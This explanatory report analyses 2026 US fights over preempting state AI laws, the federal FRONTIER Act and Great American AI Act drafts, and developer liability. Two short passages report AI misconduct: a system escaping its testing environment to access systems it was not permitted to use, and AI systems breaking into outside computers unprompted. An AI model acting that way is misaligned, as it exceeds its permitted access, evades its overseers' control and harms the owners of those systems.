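The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, in EPIC (2026), told the FTC that it lacks authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how obeying one could be a deceptive practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in EFF (2026), objected that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. They are right that an agency cannot void a state law simply by declaring it void. The law firm BCLP (2026) calls a policy statement normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. However, the FTC claims that Section 5, which is an act of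 Congress, itself preempts the state law. A court could accept that if the two laws truly conflicted, so the lack of a conflict is the more serious problem for the FTC.

EFF also argued that, even if the FTC were right about preemption, the agency would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, a judgment about viewpoints that the First Amendment forbids. EFF feared that such a vague statement would also let officials pressure AI companies informally. That pressure may be the statement's main practical effect. A company that sells its product in Colorado now has to consider whether obeying the state could bring a federal investigation, even if it would probably win the case.

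### The White House and Utah's HB 286

The administration also put pressure directly on state legislators. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk and for protecting children, report safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to state Senate leaders that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

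The bill was milder than New York's or Illinois's law in most respects and resembled SB 53, but added the children's plans. Section 8 of the order required the administration to leave state child safety laws alone in its recommendation to Congress. Bullock had warned that this exception applied only to the recommendation, not to lawsuits or funding, and the opposition to HB 286 suggests he was right to read it narrowly.

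The letter had no legal force, but the White House did not need any, because a Republican legislator in Utah has reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president that a Democratic legislator in Illinois does not. HB 286 might have failed even without the letter, since most state AI bills do. Axios described the administration's calls to state legislators as an improvised substitute for a federal policy.

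### xAI v. Weiser

The first lawsuit came from a company, xAI, which sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, to stop the state's 2024 act on AI discrimination from taking effect on June 30. Its arguments included free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, according to National Law Review.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional "disparate impact", meaning differences in results between groups. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or to "redress historic discrimination".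 The department used neither of the arguments that the executive order had suggested.

Suppose a lender's program, which has no information about race, approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. To narrow the gap, the lender or the developer might have to use applicants' race to adjust the program. The department seems to argue that a state may not push companies to do this, and that the exemption makes matters worse by letting companies discriminate in one direction. Colorado could have answered the first complaint by pointing out that the act covered only differences that were already unlawful, but the exemption would have been harder to defend.

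Even if a court accepted the department's whole argument about Colorado, the ruling would not help the administration against the frontier laws, because SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts do not regulate discrimination.

The court never ruled on the argument. The two sides and the department jointly moved to suspend the deadlines and pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung entered the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which is dated April 27, though accounts of the timing differ. The state could not penalize violations that occurred before the 15th day after a decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

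The judge approved a pause that the state had requested and did not decide whether the act was constitutional. In a commentary for WLF, Jung counts this as the task force's first victory and says the court fully blocked enforcement, which makes it sound more like a judgment than it was.

Colorado also had little desire to defend its act. Weiser was already skeptical of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, disliked it enough to support broad federal preemption. The parties noted in their joint motion that legislators might replace the act before it took effect. They did, and Polis signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, on May 14, which left the court with little reason to rule on the old one. The lawsuit probably made the rewrite more urgent, but Colorado's leaders had been looking for a way out of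 the act before xAI sued.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota was much less willing to give up its law. HF 1606 bars website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. Legislators voted for it 197 to 1. A company can owe up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not dispute the state's interest in banning the distribution of such images without consent. Its objection, under the First Amendment, was that the law restricted too much lawful expression along with the harmful images.

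The dispute was partly over whom the law should bind. xAI said its image generator, Grok Imagine, had strong protections, and it had begun suing users it claimed were getting around them, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. Andreessen Horowitz recommends punishing users, but that looks inadequate at this scale. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI added an editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. If only one in a hundred showed a real person without consent, there would be 30,000 images to trace to their makers. xAI could have prevented many of them by changing one product.

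On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry. It did not ask the judge to block the law. Its argument about federal law was weak unless Congress had meant to stop states from adopting stricter rules. The administration was also now helping to attack a law that Minnesota defended largely as protection against child sexual abuse material.

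Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on July 31 and refused on September 4 to block the law for the rest of the case. He reasoned that a company that feared serious harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment argument, according to the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

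xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while it considers the appeal. Courts normally grant such requests only if they see some merit in the appeal, which is a good sign for xAI. But the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as CBS News reported, so it does not reveal whether the judges were persuaded about free speech or simply thought the company would suffer more from waiting. Nothing suggests that they relied on the department's point about the patchwork.

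### Results without a ruling on preemption

By December 2026 none of these steps had led to a court ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law. Their effect on state legislatures is harder to measure. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026, and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the total number of laws. By a different count, 40 states had enacted at least one AI law by July 10, 2025.

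Part of that drop is due to legislative calendars. Texas, North Dakota, Montana and Nevada do not hold regular sessions in even-numbered years, and Texas and North Dakota were among the most active states in 2025. That could explain up to four of the 11 missing states. Federal pressure may explain some of the others, but legislators also drop bills for lack of time or interest.

The pressure did not stop the states that mattered most to frontier developers. California's SB 53 remained in force, New York completed the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois added its audit requirement in July, seven months after the order. If the White House letter did stop Utah's HB 286, developers gained less than it might seem, because a company that publishes a safety framework for California has already done much of what the Utah bill would have required, apart from the plans for protecting children.

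On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's preferred term for AI. It absorbed the earlier AI task force, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The earlier group's only job had been to challenge state AI laws. The new one coordinates civil and criminal cases, develops guidance on prosecuting illegal uses of AI, and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Most of its duties concern people who misuse AI.

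## Federal bills that would replace state rules, 2026

Trump's executive order of December 2025 also called for a recommendation to Congress, which the administration published on March 20, 2026. In the four-page *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

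According to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, the administration said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", should not unduly burden people's use of AI, and should not punish developers when someone else breaks the law with their products. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and could enforce them against AI developers. They would also keep control over where data centers go and the AI tools their own agencies buy.

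This is close to the division Andreessen Horowitz had proposed. California could still sue a developer for lying to its customers, but could not require it to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk.

The framework offered little to replace such state rules. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls it thin on details. For frontier models, the White House recommended that national security agencies acquire the technical ability to understand them and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers. This would have given companies no new duties. The 2025 moratorium had failed largely because it also offered little to replace state rules. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework was not tied to any bill and predicted that Congress would find it extremely hard to pass anything like it, even under Republican control.

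### Mythos and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the administration, which for months had dismissed AI's national security risks and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation with safety, and some considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' hacking abilities before release.

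On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using its export powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Anthropic sells subscriptions to the public and could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so in practice it had to withdraw the model from everyone. The department was worried about a particular vulnerability, and people disagree about how serious it was.

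Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the government seemed to be caught by surprise, relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI models, and gave the company no fair process. The administration pulled a commercial product from the market because of what its users might do with it, seven months after the leaked draft of Trump's order had dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation.

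The episode also bears on the argument that the law should punish misuse and leave developers alone. When federal officials believed a model was dangerous, they went to the developer, the only party that could withdraw it, without waiting for someone to misuse it.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already released a discussion draft of a bill on June 4, seeking comments before its introduction. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

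The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is 269 pages long and also covers subjects including AI lessons in schools and layoffs caused by AI. Its safety rules are based on California's SB 53 and in places copy it almost word for word. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering the same ten subjects as SB 53. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

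The draft is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A developer would have to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody was hurt. The fine would still be up to $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks, which no California agency can do.

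The bigger addition is a requirement that every large developer hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and its own framework, as the Illinois auditors will, and also judge whether its precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, would issue the licenses and could revoke them.

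The draft defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $2 billion of benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a model passes. The test is also rather permissive, because a very profitable model may carry a risk that most people would refuse to accept.

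Bullock found two weaknesses in these duties. The government could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The whistleblower provision covered only reports of federal law violations, so an employee who reported a serious but legal danger would have had no protection. SB 53 protects many such reports.

In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would not cover generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies such as product liability, or rules on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment.

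The ban would last three years, and the federal duties and the auditing system would expire with it unless Congress renewed them. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presents the expiry date as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. But if the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, California would have been unable to enforce its framework requirement from that day, and companies would have had until January 1, 2028, to publish a federal framework. The federal requirement would therefore have lasted two years, a year less than the ban on state rules. Most leading developers would probably have kept their frameworks online in the meantime, though no law would have required it.

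### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on July 23 with the same four colleagues. It keeps the safety rules and drops the sections on schools, jobs and research, and it changes almost every part of the earlier bargain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also bears the duties of those below it:

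| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report at each major release; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly audit of compliance; registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
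| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test resembles the one that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, although theirs was $1 billion in a single year and had no computing threshold. The federal test covers different companies from the state laws. A new laboratory that spends $2 billion over three years and earns $60 million would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, but it would be a large developer under the federal bill. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $800 million on AI development over three years would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

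The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. If a better training method let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, the department would have to ask Congress to bring that company under the act.

The bill splits the June draft's audit in two. For large developers, an ordinary auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, under rules much like those of Illinois. Only very large developers have a licensed organization judge whether their precautions are adequate. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any recommendations, and the organization then gives a signed opinion on whether that is sufficient. The bill does not require the company to follow the recommendations, so Bullock's complaint about the June draft still applies, at least until the danger is imminent. But the company must publish a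 summary of the assessment, which may embarrass it into acting.

Both versions protect licensed organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few qualified people would take on the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But the developer would still choose its assessor, and an assessor protected from lawsuits has one less reason to be strict. Most of the pressure on assessors would come from the department's power to revoke licenses. The department must revoke a license if the models an organization approved turn out not to be safe enough and the organization had not warned about the problem.

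### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organization that found such a risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. None of the three state laws on frontier developers lets a government block a dangerous model.

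The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 more days to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. A company that broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

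A company could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the power itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its main product for a month and a half before a judge considered whether the secretary had made a mistake.

The wording also gives the secretary broad discretion. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending, even if the disaster itself is years away. A model with a foreseeable and material chance of helping someone make a pathogen five years from now would therefore present an imminent risk today. A court might apply a meaning closer to the ordinary sense of "imminent", but the definition does not require it.

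Section 8 also seems to be a response to the Fable 5 order. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to give the order written reasons and an expiry date. But the limit applies only to orders based substantially on that risk. An official who cited foreign access to sensitive technology, without mentioning catastrophe, could argue that the export powers were still available.

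### What state attorneys general could do

Under either version, states would lose much of their power to write rules but could help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the companies' confidential reports and could sue for fines and court orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the federal attorney general could enforce emergency orders.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls this "cooperative federalism" and compares it to the Clean Air Act. It argues that with many enforcers, the federal government would not be a single point of failure. If the Commerce Department had little interest in AI safety and the federal government took no action, California could still sue a developer whose framework fell below the federal minimum.

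The comparison is incomplete, though, because the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter standards for factories and power plants, while these bills would give states no such freedom on the subjects they cover. The federal attorney general could also suspend a state's case by suing over the same violations, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A lenient federal settlement approved by a court would presumably end both cases.

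### Why the wording decides which state laws survive

No existing preemption statute uses the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. Bullock places it between two phrases, in breadth, that courts have interpreted. "Relating to" is very broad and can displace any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on spam email, is narrow and displaces a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. He thinks judges would probably apply "specifically regulating" based on what a state law does in practice, regardless of its label.

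His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California forbade slaughterhouses to kill pigs that could not walk, and also banned the sale of the meat. The Supreme Court held that the federal statute blocked the sales ban too, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" even though it applied to sales. If sales bans were exempt, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way. Proposition 12, California's later restriction on pork sales, survived in the *Ross* case, where the challengers could rely only on the dormant Commerce Clause.

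Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The June draft leaves rules about deployment to the states, so the rule is probably safe if the operator can comply by adding a filter that checks each reply before the child sees it. If filters miss too much and the only real remedy is to retrain the model, the rule in effect regulates development, because the draft counts training and fine-tuning as development. The law's survival would then depend on engineering evidence about filters, and might change as filters improved. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists the line between development and deployment among the draft's unresolved questions.

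Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, outside audits of that handling, and reports of safety incidents to governments. The bill expressly exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, most rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI.

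Bullock and Trahan's office have taken positions on how the June draft would affect most of the laws below. The results for the FRONTIER Act follow from the text of section 9.

| State law | What it does | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports; protects whistleblowers | Framework duty falls; the rest is uncertain | Frameworks and reports probably fall, depending on the word "new"; whistleblower protection survives |
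| California's AB 2013 | Requires summaries of training data | Falls | Survives |
| California's SB 942 | Requires large AI services to mark generated images, audio and video | Partly falls | Survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, bans developing AI systems for purposes such as producing child sexual abuse material | Bans on development probably fall | Survives |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Imposes child-safety duties on chatbot operators | Uncertain | Survives |
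| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Replaces the 2024 act on AI discrimination with lighter duties | Duties on developers probably fall; any on deployers should survive | Survives |
| A future duty like SB 1047's, to take reasonable care before releasing a model | Would make developers test their models and install safeguards | Falls | Probably survives |

The first row is uncertain under the June draft because SB 53's release reports are due when a developer deploys a model, and many incidents happen later. California could point to the clause that protects state rules on activities "upon or after" deployment. However, the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists all of SB 53, along with New York's and Illinois's acts, among the laws that the draft would turn into federal standards.

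Trahan's office and Bullock also seem to disagree about Texas. The office says the draft would preserve general laws on child sexual abuse material, which is true of a law against possessing such images. But Texas also forbids companies to develop an AI system intended to produce them, and a court would very likely consider that a specific rule on development. The June draft would have removed that rule without replacing it with a federal ban on such systems.

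The FRONTIER Act avoids these conflicts because the laws in the middle rows do not concern catastrophic risk. But it does not define the word "new". The word could mean obligations adopted after the act, in which case SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would survive. It could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, so that a state could still require whatever the act requires. Or it could mean any obligation that a company would not otherwise have had, in which case all three laws would fall. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at those three laws, which favors the last reading. The word "enforce" also supports that reading, though less strongly. But a judge who relies on the text alone may give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office. Adding words such as "including any obligation in effect on the date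 of enactment" would settle the question.

In the last row, Section 9 would displace the states' power to require reports and audits but not their power to require safety itself. This is an odd choice if the sponsors wanted to protect developers from heavy state regulation, because it displaces the lightest kind. A state could not make a developer describe its tests to the public, but it could apparently make the developer run the tests, protect its weights, and keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market. These were the duties in SB 1047 that the industry fought hardest. A state could not enforce them through outside audits or require its approval before a release. A developer would surely argue that the duties obstruct the federal scheme, but the argument's success would be uncertain because many of the current justices distrust this kind of argument.

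The incident clause, by contrast, is too broad because it covers safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If thieves stole a company's small, specialized biology model, the act would not require the company to report the theft and would probably stop a state from requiring it.

### The case for federal capacity

The strongest argument for these bills is that the federal government needs time to prepare, whether or not state laws form a patchwork. Bullock reasons that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, it will need detailed regulation, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to provide it. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now, even with modest rules. Otherwise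 the government will have to improvise in an emergency, as it did with Anthropic in June.

This is a good reason to create a federal regulator, but it doesn't justify displacing state laws by itself. California could keep collecting frameworks while a federal office built up expertise. But the sponsors needed support from both parties, and Obernolte's side wanted preemption.

The two versions also differ in how much capacity they would build. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, nearly seven times the $15 million it receives now, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. But that section would have expired after three years, and an expert might hesitate to leave a laboratory for an office that could close in 2030. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it authorizes no comparable funding, and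 its fees pay only for registering developers. It gives the rulemaking to a new under secretary for AI security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing rules for verification organizations, and the criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new report. That is a lot of work for an office with no budget of its own. The secretary would appoint the under secretary, so a secretary who doubted the need for these rules could appoint someone who shared that view.

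The sponsors' public argument was mostly about uniformity. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" and that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

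That phrase exaggerates the problem for frontier developers. Only three states have such laws, and one set of documents can meet most of their requirements. The federal bill would probably cost the largest companies more than it saved them, since it adds six-monthly assessments and daily fines. It would, however, protect them from future state laws and let them deal with a single agency. The public would gain a regulator able to reject a framework as vague as xAI's.

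Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a more concrete reason in the same statement. That week an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment and accessed systems it was not supposed to, and she thought such incidents should not be kept secret. SB 53 might not have required the company to report the incident, but the FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control of a frontier model as reportable.

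### The opposition

Most of the published criticism concerns the June draft. Its opponents had little in common except their dislike of the bargain. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

The House Democrats' commission on AI objected that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thinks this may be true but asks which other bill does, since most federal proposals had done little more than call meetings or set up voluntary programs. Some AI safety advocates also preferred state rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI appreciated the attempt but told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large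 technology companies, strongly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had already made their position clear in a letter to Congress in November 2025, before the draft existed, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

Some companies also opposed the draft, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The March framework had asked for a light standard, but the draft would have let a federally licensed auditor judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. After the Fable 5 order, the administration could no longer object that federal officials should not judge a model's safety, but it could still prefer to decide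 case by case, without a statute limiting how.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought Congress should reject it as written. His main worry was that its three-year ban on state rules for AI development would block future laws. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, and as models become more dangerous, state legislators might accept rules in 2028 that they would have refused in 2026. Congress might also leave its own modest rules in place indefinitely. He also thought it made little political sense to override popular child-safety laws in a bill that offered nothing on child safety. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

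Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade. Peters credited researchers and advocates with improving the bill after June, but they did not get everything they wanted. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, so employees would depend on the laws of their own states. The preemption also no longer expires. If New York found in 2029 that the federal incident reports left out something important, it could not require developers to report it, and Congress would have no deadline for reconsidering the preemption.

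## Who answers for harm done by a model

The federal bills of 2026 mostly cover what a developer must do before harm occurs, and they leave most disputes about who pays afterwards to the courts. Since 2025, some of the people who want the law to target users have asked legislators to protect developers from having to pay for harm that users cause. Others have proposed making developers easier to sue. In mid-2026, AI systems also broke into outside computers without anyone directing them to, a kind of harm that people debating misuse had hardly considered.

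### The White House clause

In the framework it published in March, the White House (2026) deals with developers' liability mainly in one sentence, asking Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Under that rule, if a criminal used a chatbot to write letters that cheated retired people out of their savings, a state could punish the criminal but could not fine the company that trained the chatbot.

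It is less clear whether the victims could sue the company. Damages normally compensate someone for a loss rather than punish, so a court could decide that "penalize" doesn't cover private lawsuits. A developer would answer that a $50 million verdict hurts it as much as a $50 million fine. The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws that protect consumers. If a state used its ordinary consumer law to sue a developer that had ignored hundreds of complaints about the letters, one sentence of the framework would protect the lawsuit and another would seem to forbid it. The White House did not explain which should prevail.

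Just Security reads the clause broadly. State law has long held manufacturers liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, and on this reading the clause would end that liability for AI. A narrower reading would block only laws that punish a developer simply because a customer broke the law. Even SB 1047 did not do that, since the state would have had to show that the developer had breached a duty of its own. The narrow reading would therefore change very little, and developers would surely argue for the broad one.

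### Bills that would shield developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covered AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in their work. If a doctor relied on a model and harmed a patient, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, as long as the developer had published the model's known limits and its main instructions and had not been reckless. Similarly, under drug law, a manufacturer that properly warns doctors usually does not have to warn each patient. But a doctor who can read the results of a drug trial may have no way to tell why a model overlooked a tumor.

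Congress has not passed the RISE Act. Of the selected federal AI bills that the law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks, it listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August 3, 2026. That act deals with intimate images posted without consent.

Illinois's SB 3444 went further, because it applied to catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed it. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol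 and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report.

Carelessness alone would therefore not have made a developer liable. Suppose a protocol calls for one week of tests on whether a model can help make a pathogen, when a careful company would have spent two months. The developer follows the protocol and releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to kill 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that the tests were too short. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. If the terrorist had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the bill would not have applied, and the families would have had a stronger claim because they could have sued for negligence.

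One argument for treating the largest harms differently is that a single verdict could bankrupt a developer, and the fear of it might discourage useful work. But when Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, it also arranged for money to compensate victims, whereas SB 3444 had no compensation fund.

The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so it could apparently have dropped its promised monitoring the next day and kept its immunity. It could also have qualified by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a company that already published its documents under California's SB 53 could have claimed immunity in Illinois with almost no extra work.

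Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question did not mention SB 3444's conditions, which might have softened some answers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill never got out of committee and the Senate sent it back to its assignments committee on May 22. By a week later, the legislature had passed SB 315, which includes audits.

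California's SB 813, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes, would have tied similar liability protection for developers to standards set by outside bodies. The federal bills would protect the outside assessor instead of the developer. Under the text of the FRONTIER Act that the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) posted, victims could sue a licensed assessor for willful misconduct only over death or serious physical injury. If a model that an assessor had dishonestly approved wrecked $1 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the assessor.

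### Gun makers and online platforms

Congress has protected other industries from lawsuits over their customers' conduct. The closest precedent for the White House clause is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with guns.

Under the act's exceptions, victims can sue a dealer who hands a gun to someone obviously dangerous, or a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and so causes the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against the maker of the rifle, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by Mexico because it had not plausibly alleged that gun makers helped dealers break the law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a bill that six House Republicans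 introduced in June to "clarify" the act's protections.

The comparison with gun makers works best for models with published weights. A gun maker cannot see whom a buyer is aiming at or stop the gun from firing, and a developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded it. But a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse it. Federal law requires gun dealers to get licenses and check buyers' backgrounds. The White House framework offered developers protection similar to that of gun makers, with almost no duties in return.

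The 2005 act also allows some lawsuits over defective guns, as long as nobody fired the gun in a deliberate crime. If a pistol goes off in its holster because of a bad design, the maker can be liable. A model that attacks a company on its own is more like that pistol than like a gun used in a robbery.

Online platforms rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posts. If someone posts a libelous review, the writer is liable but the site generally is not. A website loses that protection for material it helped to create, which makes the analogy to AI difficult, because a chatbot developer's own model composes the reply.

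Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says it is unsettled whether Section 230 covers generative AI, though the group thinks it does not. The White House clause would make the answer less important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* notes that the framework sidesteps Section 230 by proposing a new rule for developers.

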